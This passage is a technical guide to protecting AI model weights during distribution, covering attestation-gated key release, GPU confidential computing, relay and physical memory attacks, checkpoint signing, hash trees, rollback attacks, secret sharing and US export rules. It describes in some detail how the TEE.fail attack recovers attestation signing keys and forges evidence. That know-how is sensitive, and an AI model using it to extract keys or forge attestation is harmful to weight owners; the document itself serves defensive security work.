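Approving M protects the owner only to the extent that the owner knows what software it represents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that every party be able to audit the source code and that the build be reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical image. The owner can then compile the source and compare the hashes. The image should contain no secrets, because the host can normally read it before it starts.

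### Extending the protection to the GPU

The GPU needs protection as well as the CPU, because the weights have to move to the GPU for the model to run. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode that blocks the host from accessing the GPU's memory and turns off debugging features that could reveal its contents. Software in the virtual machine checks the GPU's evidence and sets up an encrypted session with it. The weights then travel from the CPU to the GPU encrypted, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival.

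This arrangement needs two protected areas, one on each processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler one, in which only the GPU can obtain the key and the CPU passes on ciphertext it cannot read. A third option attaches an ordinary GPU to a protected CPU and relies on the hardware to block other access. The guide calls this "not airtight", because the weights travel between the two processors unencrypted.

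### Where the key service runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options for the key service. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own key service, which often already supports attestation. But the provider could then bypass the release rules and decrypt the weights, and so could anyone who takes over the owner's administrator account.

If the owner runs the key service on its own machine, the provider no longer controls the keys. The owner then has to secure the service and its network connection, and write the code that checks the evidence. A mistake in that code could let a malicious image pass as an approved one.

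The key service can also run inside the trusted execution environment, so that the key is created there and never leaves. According to the guide, RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* effectively requires this for models that need protection from the most capable states. This setup is hard to build because some protected machines have no permanent storage and would lose the key in a restart.

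For the riskiest models, the guide suggests keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. A long-running inference server would need the service only occasionally. A worker in a run like INTELLECT-2 gets a new checkpoint every 14 minutes, so the service would be online most of the time unless one key covered many checkpoints.

### Sending the release conditions with the weights

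NVIDIA's design stores the conditions for release in the key service. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a draft standard in September 2026 that attaches them to the model instead. Imran Siddique, its chief platform officer, explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A Weight Custody Manifest, or WCM, identifies the weights and lists the approved software measurements and the required hardware evidence. The model's builder and the custodian, who operates the key service, sign it.

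Releasing the key resembles the exchange above. The machine receives a single-use challenge and returns CPU evidence, plus GPU evidence if the manifest requires it. It binds this evidence to a temporary public key. The key service checks all of this and encrypts the requested key with the temporary public key. The service must also know in advance which manifest to accept, because an attacker could write a different manifest and validly sign it with other keys.

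WCM also requires a machine to renew its authorisation at set intervals or stop serving the model and erase the key. This lets the owner withdraw access, which NVIDIA's release flow does not describe how to do. But the software that holds the key must also erase it, and that software needs a clock that the host cannot turn back. Siddique acknowledges that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the key is gone from memory.

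The evidence that WCM works is still thin. In Siddique's demonstration, the key service released a placeholder key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one, but the program simulated the hardware evidence. All 91 checks in the public test suite pass, but according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), they also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Siddique describes the suite as a self-test, not independent certification. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds, but so far that is the company's own report.

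### Evidence relayed from another machine

A dishonest host can try to obtain the key by using another machine's evidence. It must control an unapproved machine's network connection and have access to an approved machine that will answer requests for evidence. When the key service sends its nonce, the host forwards it to the approved machine and returns the genuine reply as its own.

The nonce does not prevent this, because the evidence is fresh. If the key service then sends the key to whatever machine is at the other end of the connection, the unapproved machine gets it. OPAQUE's design and the design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic defeat the attack by encrypting the key to P, whose private half exists only in the approved machine. In NVIDIA's flow, the secure channel protects against the attack only if it ends at the machine that produced the evidence.

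The GPU raises the same problem, since a host could present evidence from a GPU in another building. The attested software in the virtual machine normally rules this out, because it sends weights only to the GPU with which it has set up an encrypted session. But an attacker who can forge the CPU's evidence can replace that software, and then needs only genuine evidence from a GPU elsewhere to pass attestation.

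### A compromised key-service administrator

An attacker can bypass the protected hardware by changing the rules for releasing the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a stolen administrator account at Amazon's cloud service. The thief finds the encrypted weights in storage and the key that protects them, edits the key's policy to gain permission to decrypt, and then decrypts the complete model.

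NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design does not cover, so the owner must defend against it. The owner can log every release, require two people to approve a policy change, or split the key among several holders.

An owner that retires a software image because of a security flaw may neglect to remove the image's measurement from the approved list. An attacker can then start the old image, exploit the known flaw and receive the key, because the measurement is still approved. The owner has to remove the measurement as soon as it retires the image.

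### Vulnerable code inside the protected area

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If the approved inference program has a flaw that lets a specially written request run code, its measurement is still correct and the key service will still release the key. Any attacker who can send data to the program can then read the weights from inside it, where the memory protection does not apply.

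All of the protected machine's network traffic passes through the host, so the host can attack the machine by sending malformed replies to the software that looks up addresses, sets up TLS connections or contacts the key service. NVIDIA excludes vulnerable inference code from its threat model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise removing every library and open port that the program does not need, and refusing to release keys to a machine in debug mode.

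That advice is hard to follow when serving language models, since the software typically includes large libraries such as PyTorch. The program may also be dangerous by design, as Siddique notes for the Agentic AI Foundation, because an approved application with a function for exporting the weights can still export them after attestation.

### Physical attacks on memory

Trusted execution environments encrypt what they write to the server's memory chips. To save time and space, current Intel and AMD server processors use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the memory connection can therefore see when a value repeats, but can't read it.

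Chuang, Seto and colleagues exploited this in *TEE.fail* (2025). Using parts costing less than $1,000, they built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and records the traffic. They also controlled the server's operating system, as a dishonest host would. They used the operating system to slow down the processor's attestation software, and recorded the memory traffic while it signed.

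The signature scheme, ECDSA, needs a new secret number u for each signature. For a message with hash z, the signature is a pair (v, s), where v is derived from u and

s = u⁻¹(z + v·q) mod N.

Here q is the private signing key and N is a public constant. Repeated ciphertexts revealed which values the processor used at each step of calculating v, and from these the researchers reconstructed u. One signature was then enough to find the key:

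q = (s·u − z)·v⁻¹ mod N.

With q, an attacker can sign evidence that reports any measurement. The signature verifies as one from a genuine processor, so the key service releases the data key to a program running in ordinary memory. Help Net Security points out in its account of WCM that a valid signature does not show whether the signing key is authorised or has been extracted by an attacker. Binding the data key to P does not help, because the attacker chose P.

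The table compares TEE.fail with three other such attacks: *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and colleagues, 2024), *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester and colleagues, 2025) and *WireTap* (Seto and colleagues, 2025). DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. Intel's SGX protects single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect virtual machines.

| Attack | Access needed | Result | Vendors' reply |
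|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Control of the host and brief access to a memory module's configuration chip; about $10 of parts | False evidence for SEV-SNP machines | AMD issued a firmware update |
| Battering RAM | Control of the host and an interposer on DDR4 memory; about $50 | Plaintext from SGX; false evidence for SEV-SNP machines | Intel and AMD: physical attacks are outside the threat model |
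| WireTap | Control of the host and an interposer on DDR4 memory; under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key | Intel: outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail | Control of the host and an interposer on DDR5 memory; under $1,000 | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX; signing keys of programs in SEV-SNP machines | Intel and AMD: outside the threat model; AMD planned no fix |

These attacks require someone to open the server, so they do not help a remote intruder who has stolen an administrator's password. But a hosting company can open its own servers at any time, so the protection is much weaker for an owner who distrusts the company than for one who only fears that someone will break into the company's systems. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND's requirements for the most sensitive weights include protection against physical attacks, which the processor makers exclude.

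An owner can reduce the risk by accepting evidence only from an approved list of processors in buildings it has reason to trust. An extracted key is tied to the processor it came from, so extracting one from a server bought for that purpose would no longer help an attacker, though a key from a server on the list would still work.

### What the protection costs on a GPU

The slowdown comes mainly from the connection between CPU and GPU. When NVIDIA introduced the H100's confidential mode, it measured about 4 GB per second across that connection, because the CPU has to encrypt everything it sends. At that rate, a 62 GB checkpoint takes 15.5 seconds to load. Without encryption, the connection can carry about 60 GB per second, so loading would take roughly one second. A worker that loads a new checkpoint every 14 minutes would lose a little under 2% of its time.

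Once the weights are in the GPU, the GPU computes at almost its normal speed. Researchers at Phala Network, a company that sells confidential computing, tested the H100 and the later H200 in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). The slowdown stayed below 7% for typical language-model requests and was close to zero for the largest model and for long inputs. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and colleagues measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8% on the H100, which shrank as they processed more requests together. Larger models and longer inputs require more computation for each byte that crosses the connection, so encryption slows the work less.

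NVIDIA claims that its newer Blackwell GPUs have nearly the same throughput with and without the protection. The H100 figures can't be assumed to apply to models spread across several GPUs, because the connections between the GPUs also need protection.

### Encrypted transfers under US export rules

A relay in another country can raise a legal problem as well as a technical one, because sending controlled technology abroad normally counts as an export. The US Export Administration Regulations contain an exemption for encrypted transfers in section 734.18(a)(5). It applies if the transfer meets four conditions:

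- The technology or software is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it.
- The encryption meets the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, with key management that follows NIST guidance, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the data in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. Passing through such a country over the Internet does not count as storage.

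Under the regulations, end-to-end encryption means that data stays encrypted between the sender (or the sender's in-country security boundary) and the recipient (or the recipient's in-country security boundary), and that no third party receives the means of decryption. TLS on each hop does not meet this definition. Letting a cloud provider hold the key in its own key service is also hard to reconcile with it. A content delivery network could meet the definition and still break the storage condition by keeping a copy in China, so the owner has to control where the network stores the files.

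Attestation-gated release fits the definition less clearly. The key enters the host's machine in a form the host is not supposed to be able to read. The exemption dates from 2016 and does not mention trusted execution environments. An owner would have to argue that the host has not received the means of decryption, and TEE.fail makes that argument harder if the host has physical access to the machine.

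The exemption covers sending the data but does not give the recipient the right to read it. Under section 734.19, anyone who sends a decryption key knowing that it will release controlled technology without the required licence needs the same authorisation they would need to send the technology itself.

These rules matter most if the weights themselves are controlled. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department created such a control, entry 4E091, as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it. It planned to formalize the rescission later and issue a replacement.

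Unless a later rule has changed this, the department is not enforcing any control specific to model weights. Entry 4E091 may still be in the regulations, because an announcement alone does not remove it, so an owner should check the current Commerce Control List before a transfer. Even without a dedicated entry, sanctions and the restrictions on particular users and military uses can apply to private weights. Openly published weights generally fall outside the regulations.

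## Detecting altered, missing and outdated pieces

The authentication tags on encrypted segments reveal changes by a relay, but anyone who holds the data key can compute valid tags. If a hundred workers share the key, one of them could work with a relay to pass off its own weights as the trainer's. Openly published weights may be unencrypted and therefore have no tags. In both cases the recipient needs another way to check what it received.

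### How SHARDCAST checks a checkpoint

SHARDCAST, the relay network of the INTELLECT-2 run, cuts each checkpoint into pieces called shards. Workers start downloading the first shards before the relays have received the last ones.

Each worker chooses its own relays. It first requests a dummy file from every relay to estimate the relay's bandwidth and how often requests succeed. It then picks relays at random, with probabilities proportional to

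success rate × bandwidth,

and updates its estimates as it goes. Jaghouar and colleagues report that this works better than always choosing the fastest relay, because a worker can use several connections at once. An adjustment to the estimates makes workers occasionally retry relays they have been neglecting.

The formula rewards speed and reliability, which a malicious relay can also offer. Suppose two honest relays each provide 200 megabits per second and succeed 90% of the time, while a malicious one provides 600 and never fails. The scores are 180, 180 and 600, so the malicious relay gets 62.5% of the requests.

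After downloading all the shards, the worker joins them, computes the SHA-256 hash of the whole file and compares it with a reference checksum from the training cluster. If the two differ, the worker discards the file and moves on to the next checkpoint instead of retrying, because the current one would probably be out of date before a second download finished.

This check catches accidental damage but not tampering by a malicious relay, because the reference checksum also travels through the relays. Jaghouar and colleagues, who trust the relays, do not mention signing the checksum. Without a signature, a relay could replace the weights W with its own weights W′ and the checksum with H(W′), and the worker's check would still pass.

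In INTELLECT-2, workers submit a compact record of the model's internal values with their answers, and validators recompute those values with the correct weights. If a relay substituted the weights and the worker didn't notice, the worker's answers would fail this check, and the run would penalise and expel the worker even though the relay was at fault. The validators would keep the bad answers out of training, but a company that downloaded a model to serve customers would have no validators to check its answers.

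### Signing the checksum

The trainer can prevent the substitution by signing the hash together with the name of the run and the version number:

σ = Sign(t, (run, version, H(W))),

where t is the trainer's private key. The relay can still send W′, but it cannot produce a valid signature on H(W′). The workers must get the matching public key by a route the relays do not control, for example with the software they install.

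Hashing is fast enough to check model checkpoints. Miahi and Belilovsky took 0.8 seconds to hash and check a 14 GB checkpoint. At that rate, 62 GB would take about 3.5 seconds.

A signed hash of the whole file, like a single authentication tag, does not let the worker check any data until the download ends. If the check fails, the worker also cannot tell which relay sent the bad shard.

### Checking each piece with a hash tree

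The trainer could instead sign a list with one hash for each piece. At 1 MiB per piece, the 62 GB checkpoint needs 59,128 hashes, or 1.9 MB. A worker that downloads the list first can check each piece as it arrives.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, allows the same check when the worker has only one 32-byte hash in advance. For a file with four pieces, P₁ to P₄, the trainer does the following:

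1. It hashes each piece: hᵢ = H(0 ∥ Pᵢ).
2. It hashes the results in pairs: h₁₂ = H(1 ∥ h₁ ∥ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(1 ∥ h₃ ∥ h₄).
3. It hashes those two values to get the root: r = H(1 ∥ h₁₂ ∥ h₃₄).
4. It signs r, the version and the number of pieces.

Suppose P₃ arrives first. The relay sends h₄ and h₁₂ with it. The worker computes h₃ from the piece, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ and compares the result with r. If the relay has changed P₃, h₄ or h₁₂, the result will differ from r, unless the relay has found two inputs with the same hash. Sending P₄ in place of P₃ also fails, because the worker would put P₄'s hash on the left of the pair, where h₃ belongs.

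The prefixes 0 and 1 distinguish pieces from pairs of hashes. Without them, a relay could present the 64 bytes of h₁ ∥ h₂ as a piece of the file. The worker can use the signed number of pieces to check whether any are missing.

Doubling the number of pieces adds only one hash to each proof. For 59,128 pieces, a proof contains at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. Sending a full proof with every piece would add about 30 MB, because neighbouring proofs share many hashes that would be sent repeatedly. The plain list therefore adds less data for a worker that downloads the whole checkpoint, while the tree suits a recipient that needs only a few pieces, such as one layer of the model.

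With either method, the worker can identify the relay that sent a bad piece, stop using it and fetch that piece elsewhere. Jaghouar and colleagues note that checking individual shards would also let workers pass them to each other without having to trust each other.

### Signing a released model

A released model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. If the owner signs each file separately, a relay can combine new weights with an old tokenizer, and both signatures will still be valid. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, therefore recommends signing a manifest that lists the hash of every file.

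The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has standardised such a manifest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the signature and manifest sit in a separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged. The recipient checks that the signature comes from someone it trusts, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. A recipient that uses only some of the files can check just those. The signing software can hash portions of very large files separately.

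The owner can sign with an ordinary private key or use Sigstore, a service that removes the need to guard a long-lived key. With Sigstore, the owner logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft and receives a short-lived certificate tied to that account. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the service records each signing event in a log that only allows additions, and the recipient checks a proof that the log contains the event. To discover misuse of the account, the owner has to check the log for signatures they did not make, which can reveal the misuse only after it has happened.

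Signing can reveal information about a private model. A public log shows who signed and when, so an owner may prefer a private Sigstore server, which the software supports. Many fine-tuned models keep the tokenizer of a public base model, so a relay that sees the tokenizer's hash in the manifest could identify the base model even if every file is encrypted. The owner can avoid this by listing the hashes of the encrypted files instead.

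NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site, Kaggle, has also integrated the specification.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key or account signed these exact files, but not that the model is accurate, fair or safe. If someone planted a backdoor in the training data, or an insider changed the weights before the owner signed them, the signature will still verify. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training as well as at publication, to give an insider less opportunity to make changes in between. It also recommends verifying again just before loading, because a file can change on the recipient's disk. An owner can add claims to the signed statement, such as a test score, but the signature proves only who made them.

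Signing protects a model from alteration by a distributor only if recipients verify the signature, so CoSAI overstates the protection when it calls this risk "completely eliminated". Signing also doesn't stop a distributor from serving an older release with its original signature. Maruseac and colleagues list the model's version among the details they still want to add to the format.

### Old checkpoints with valid signatures

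A relay can save version 40 of a checkpoint with its signature and deliver it when a worker needs version 45. A short delay may do little harm in reinforcement learning. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that training on answers from weights up to four steps old worked as well as training without delay. Sheng and colleagues warn that longer delays can harm learning. A worker that mistakes version 40 for version 45 may also be expelled, because its answers will not match the version it claims to have used. Outside training, an old release may have a security flaw that the owner has since fixed.

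The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, distinguishes two such attacks. In a rollback attack, the relay supplies a version older than one the recipient already knows about. To prevent this, the signed manifest includes a version number that rises with every release. The recipient stores the highest number it has seen and refuses anything lower.

Version numbers reveal outdated pieces only if the recipient compares each new number with the stored one. Enginsight describes a flaw that made go-tuf, an implementation of TUF, ignore the stored data and compare new version numbers with zero, so it accepted every version. A worker that has just joined a training run has a similar problem because it has no earlier number to compare against.

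In a freeze attack, the relay keeps serving the version that the recipient already has and hides all later ones. The version number never falls, so the counter does not detect this. The owner can instead add an expiry time to the signed statement. If the trainer publishes a checkpoint every 20 minutes and each statement expires after 45, a worker will notice within 45 minutes that updates have stopped.

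Expiry times require an accurate clock on the worker and regular signing by the owner, even when nothing has changed. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this "by far the most controversial part of TUF", because it addresses a narrow threat. Regular signing is a greater burden for software that changes twice a year than for a training run that signs new checkpoints all day. If the expiry time is too short, a brief trainer outage would stop every worker.

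INTELLECT-2's workers already query a separate server regularly to find out which training step needs more answers. If the signed manifest included the step number, even a worker that had just joined could compare it with the server's and detect an old checkpoint immediately. The worker would need an authenticated connection to that server, since a relay that could forge the server's response could make the old step look current.

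Version numbers also allow what The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack. Someone who briefly obtains the signing key could sign a manifest with the highest possible version number. Recipients would then reject every genuine update as a rollback until the owner replaced the key and had them reset their stored version numbers.

### Repairing a broken chain of patches

A worker applies a sparse patch by writing the new values over its copy of the previous version, so each version depends on every patch since the last full checkpoint.

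Suppose a worker has version 6, misses patch 7 and applies patch 8. Weights that changed in version 7 but not in version 8 keep their old values, so the worker has a model that the trainer never produced. This can happen even if both patches have valid signatures. In a 7-billion-weight model where 1% of the weights change at each step, patch 7 would contain about 70 million new values. If each patch changed a random 1% of the weights, half of the errors would remain 69 patches later. The model might still produce plausible text, so the fault could go unnoticed.

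Each patch in Miahi and Belilovsky's system includes the SHA-256 hash of the complete weights that should result. The worker computes the hash after applying the patch and rejects a mismatch. The trainer also signs a manifest of all the files, so a storage provider cannot replace a patch and its hash together. Every reconstruction in their experiments passed the check, but they report no tests with deliberate tampering.

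The trainer publishes a full checkpoint every 50 steps so that workers can repair a broken chain. A worker that has missed a patch downloads the latest full checkpoint and applies the patches that follow it. The table gives the times for a 7-billion-weight model over a connection of 400 megabits per second. The last row extends Miahi and Belilovsky's measurements to the longest possible chain.

| Update needed | Download | Total time |
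|---|---|---|
| One patch | 108 MB | 3.9 s |
| Full checkpoint and 9 patches | 15 GB | 315 s |
| Full checkpoint and 49 patches | 19 GB | about 471 s |

Their procedure has a worker download the full checkpoint whenever it is more than one version behind, even if the missing patches are still available. A relay could exploit this by delaying one 108 MB patch until the next one appears, forcing the worker to download at least 14 GB. A worker with an intact copy could avoid the full download by applying the missing patches in order, which takes about four seconds per patch.

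If a relay loses the first patch after a full checkpoint, workers that do not yet have it cannot advance until the next full checkpoint, 49 updates later. With one update every six minutes, as in Miahi and Belilovsky's deployment, they could wait almost five hours. The trainer uploads a full checkpoint if a patch fails to upload, but this does not help if the relay accepts the patch and loses it later. More frequent full checkpoints would shorten the wait, but each is about 130 times as large as a patch. Keeping a second copy of every patch on another relay adds less data.

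The system is also open to a freeze attack. Workers check small marker files to see which patches are ready, but Miahi and Belilovsky describe no signature or expiry time for these files. A storage provider could hide the newest markers, and the workers would continue as if they were up to date.

### When a relay refuses to deliver

No check can make a relay deliver data. An attacker who controls the connection can always block updates, so The Update Framework is designed to ensure only that the recipient notices when this happens.

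Even with several relays, a worker has to recognise one that withholds data. SHARDCAST's formula sends fewer requests to a relay that often fails, but a relay could deliver test files promptly and withhold only the newest checkpoint. It could also deliver very slowly without refusing any request. At 100 megabits per second, 62 GB takes about 83 minutes, by which time the trainer will have published newer versions. Workers therefore need a deadline for each piece, after which they request it from another relay.

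If three relays each fail independently 5% of the time, all three will fail at the same time 0.0125% of the time. Relays run by the same company are not independent, because one decision or fault can stop them all. If every relay refuses, a worker can keep using its current weights only until their signed statement expires.

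## Splitting data so that no relay holds enough to read it

An owner who uses several relays in case one refuses to deliver can also use them to keep the data secret, by dividing it so that no single relay has enough to read any of it. Simply cutting up the file does not achieve this. If the owner cuts the 62 GB checkpoint into five 12.4 GB files and gives one to each relay, every relay can read about 6.2 billion of the model's 31 billion weights. Four relays that pool their files have 80% of the model, and could keep those weights fixed while they train replacements for the rest. Also, if one relay loses its file, nobody can rebuild the checkpoint.

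Secret sharing splits a secret into shares. Any group of shares that meets a set threshold can rebuild the secret, and a smaller group reveals nothing about it. The simplest form has two shares and needs both to rebuild the secret. To split a checkpoint W, the owner generates a random bit string R of the same length, then gives R to one relay and W ⊕ R to the other. Each share alone is random, but XORing the two gives W.

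### Shamir's threshold scheme

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to set the threshold lower than the number of shares. For a threshold of two, his scheme relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose an owner wants to share the number 5 among three relays so that any two can recover it. The owner picks a random slope, say 7, and uses the line

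q(x) = 5 + 7x (mod 11),

where "mod 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The secret is the value at x = 0, and the relays get the next three values:

- relay 1: 5 + 7 = 12, which leaves 1
- relay 2: 5 + 14 = 19, which leaves 8
- relay 3: 5 + 21 = 26, which leaves 4

A recipient with the shares 1 and 8 subtracts 1 from 8 to find the slope, 7, and then subtracts the slope from the first share to go back one step: 1 − 7 = −6, which equals 5 modulo 11. The other two pairs of shares also give 5.

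Relay 1 knows only that the line has the value 1 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 1, and if it were 9, the slope would have to be 3. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the owner chose the slope at random, so all eleven secrets are still equally likely. Cryptographers call this perfect secrecy. No amount of computing power can break it, including a quantum computer's.

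The scheme needs the remainders to keep the secret hidden. With ordinary whole numbers, relay 2's share would be 19, which is the secret plus twice the slope. Twice the slope is even, so relay 2 would know that the secret was odd.

For a threshold of k, the owner replaces the line with a polynomial that has k − 1 random coefficients:

q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p),

where D is the secret and p is a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of shares. Any k shares determine the polynomial, while k − 1 shares leave every value of D equally likely. With five shares and a threshold of three, the owner can lose any two shares and still recover the secret, and a thief who steals any two learns nothing.

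Shamir intended his scheme for short secrets such as keys. An owner can split a wrapping key among several people so that no single key-service administrator can decrypt the weights. Senior staff can be given more shares. But a machine must combine the shares before anyone can use the key, and an attacker who controls that machine at that moment gets the whole key.

### Sharing a whole checkpoint

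Each share in Shamir's scheme is as large as the secret, so sharing the 62 GB checkpoint among five relays takes 310 GB of storage. At INTELLECT-2's transfer rate, uploading the shares one after another would take about 70 minutes, compared with 14 for the checkpoint alone. A threshold of three also requires two random numbers for every number in the checkpoint, or 124 GB of random data.

*Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* (2025) cites a proof by Karnin and colleagues that no scheme with perfect secrecy can use shares smaller than the checkpoint. Someone who holds two of the three shares needed to rebuild the checkpoint must still consider every possible checkpoint equally likely. The third share determines which one is correct, so it needs at least as many possible values as the checkpoint has.

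Krawczyk (1993), in *Secret Sharing Made Short*, got around this limit by settling for computational secrecy, which means that an attacker cannot learn anything in a realistic amount of computing time. Ordinary encryption offers the same kind of secrecy. For five relays and a threshold of three, the owner does the following:

1. It encrypts the checkpoint under a random key K.
2. It turns the ciphertext into five fragments, any three of which rebuild it.
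3. It splits K into five shares with Shamir's scheme, also with a threshold of three.
4. It sends each relay one fragment and, over a private channel, one share of the key.

The second step uses information dispersal, which Michael Rabin introduced. It can use the same polynomials as secret sharing but fills all the coefficients with data. If the data is the two numbers 5 and 7, the line 5 + 7x again gives the fragments 1, 8 and 4, and any two of them recover both numbers. Each fragment is half the size of the data, because the 7 is now data rather than a random number that the recipient throws away.

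Dispersal alone does not keep data secret. Relay 1's fragment shows that the two numbers add up to 1 modulo 11, so if its operator guesses that the first is 5, they can work out that the second is 7. An operator who suspected that the checkpoint was a lightly modified copy of a public model could test that guess against the relay's fragment. The owner prevents this by encrypting the checkpoint before splitting it.

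The table compares the methods for the 62 GB checkpoint and five relays.

| Method | Each relay stores | Total | Relays needed | What one relay learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting into five files | 12.4 GB | 62 GB | 5 | A fifth of the weights |
| Shamir's scheme | 62 GB | 310 GB | 3 | Nothing |
| Dispersal without encryption | 20.7 GB | 103 GB | 3 | Relations between weights |
| Krawczyk's method | 20.7 GB and 32 bytes | 103 GB | 3 | Nothing, unless it breaks the cipher |

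Krawczyk proved that his method is as secure as the encryption it uses. Suppose a program could determine from two relays' shares which of two equally long checkpoints the owner had shared. An attacker with only a ciphertext could then use that program to break the encryption. The attacker would cut the ciphertext into fragments and give the program two of them, along with two randomly generated key shares. Two genuine key shares also look completely random, so the program would be right just as often as with the relays' real shares, and its answer would reveal which checkpoint the ciphertext contained.

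Losing perfect secrecy matters little in practice. Krawczyk points out that most systems with perfect secret sharing already depend on computational secrecy elsewhere, such as when they encrypt the shares for delivery or generate random numbers from a short seed.

If the owner and the recipient already share a key, the relays can't read the checkpoint, and dispersal only protects against losing it. Splitting the key among the relays is useful when the owner doesn't yet know who the recipient will be, or doesn't want any single machine to store the key. But with Krawczyk's method, any three of the five relays can read the checkpoint by working together, while with ordinary end-to-end encryption even all five can't.

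### All-or-nothing transforms

An all-or-nothing transform makes a file unreadable to anyone who lacks even one substantial part of it, and it does so without a secret key. Ronald Rivest proposed the idea in 1997. In a simple version, the owner encrypts the checkpoint W under a random key K and attaches K in disguised form:

C = Enc(K, W) and Z = K ⊕ H(C),

where H is a hash function. Anyone who has all of C can compute H(C), XOR it with Z to get K, and decrypt. Someone who lacks part of C can't compute the hash, so K stays hidden and even the parts of C they hold are unreadable. The missing part only has to be too long to guess.

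This repairs the original plan of cutting the checkpoint into five files. The owner applies the transform, cuts the result into five and gives each relay 12.4 GB. Any four relays together now learn nothing, and the total size is still 62 GB, plus 32 bytes for Z. Losing one file still destroys the checkpoint, but the owner can combine the transform with information dispersal so that any three of five fragments are enough to recover it. This brings the total to 103 GB, the same as in Krawczyk's method, but there are no key shares to deliver separately.

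Because the transform has no secret key, anyone who collects enough pieces can reverse it. That includes an observer on the recipient's network connection, which all the pieces pass through, so the owner still has to encrypt each connection.

### False shares

A relay can return a false share, and in the basic scheme the recipient will not notice. Suppose relay 3 in the example returns 6 instead of 4. The recipient combines it with relay 1's share, finds a slope of 8 and concludes that the secret is 4. If the secret is a key for authenticated encryption, decryption will fail, and the recipient will know that a share was false but not which relay sent it. With five relays and a threshold of three, it can try the ten possible groups of three until one produces a working key.

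Trying every group is fast for a 32-byte key but slow for 20 GB fragments. Krawczyk has the owner sign every fragment and key share so the recipient can discard false ones immediately. A signed manifest of the fragments' hashes would do the same. When public keys aren't available, Krawczyk suggests spreading hashes of the shares across the relays, which works as long as most relays are honest.

An honest majority is necessary even with signatures. If t of the n relays are malicious and the threshold is m, secrecy requires t < m, because the malicious relays could otherwise read the data. Delivery requires m ≤ n − t, because the honest relays must be able to rebuild the data alone. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2t + 1, so at most two of five relays can be malicious.

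### Renewing the shares

An attacker may steal one share in January and another in June. Shamir noted that the owner can keep the two shares from revealing the secret by replacing the polynomial between the thefts with a new one that has the same secret. In the example, changing the slope from 7 to 10 gives the line 5 + 10x and the shares 4, 3 and 2. An attacker who combines relay 1's old share, 1, with relay 2's new share, 3, gets a slope of 2 and the wrong secret, 10.

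Renewal is practical for keys. With Krawczyk's method, the owner sends out five new key shares, 160 bytes in total, and leaves the fragments where they are. If the whole checkpoint had been shared with Shamir's scheme, the owner would have to send 310 GB again.

Renewal also requires the relays to delete their old shares, which an untrusted relay might not do. It therefore protects against an outsider who breaks into honest relays one at a time, but not against relays that keep every share they receive and later pool them.

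### How many channels may be corrupt

The signatures described above help only if the recipient already has the owner's genuine public key. Dolev, Dwork and colleagues (1993), in *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission*, studied secure communication without any key agreed in advance. In their model, n separate channels connect the sender to the recipient. An adversary with unlimited computing power can read and alter everything on t of them, and the sender does not know which. The message must stay completely secret and always arrive correctly.

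This requires at least 3t + 1 channels if the recipient cannot reply, but 2t + 1 are enough if the recipient can. The table adds two cases in which the parties already have a key and accept computational secrecy.

| What the parties have | Channels needed | Corrupt channels tolerated out of five |
|---|---|---|
| No key, one message only | 3t + 1 | 1 |
| No key, but the recipient can reply | 2t + 1 | 2 |
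| The sender's public key for signatures | 2t + 1 | 2 |
| A shared secret key | t + 1 | 4 |

The example modulo 11 shows why one-way transmission needs the extra channels. With three channels, one of them corrupt, the recipient might receive 1, 8 and 6. The three points are not on a line, so the recipient knows that a share is false. But any of the three could be the false one, because any two points lie on a line. With a fourth channel, the recipient would also receive 0, the genuine value at x = 4. The first, second and fourth points lie on one line and the third does not, so the recipient can identify the false share and recover the secret.

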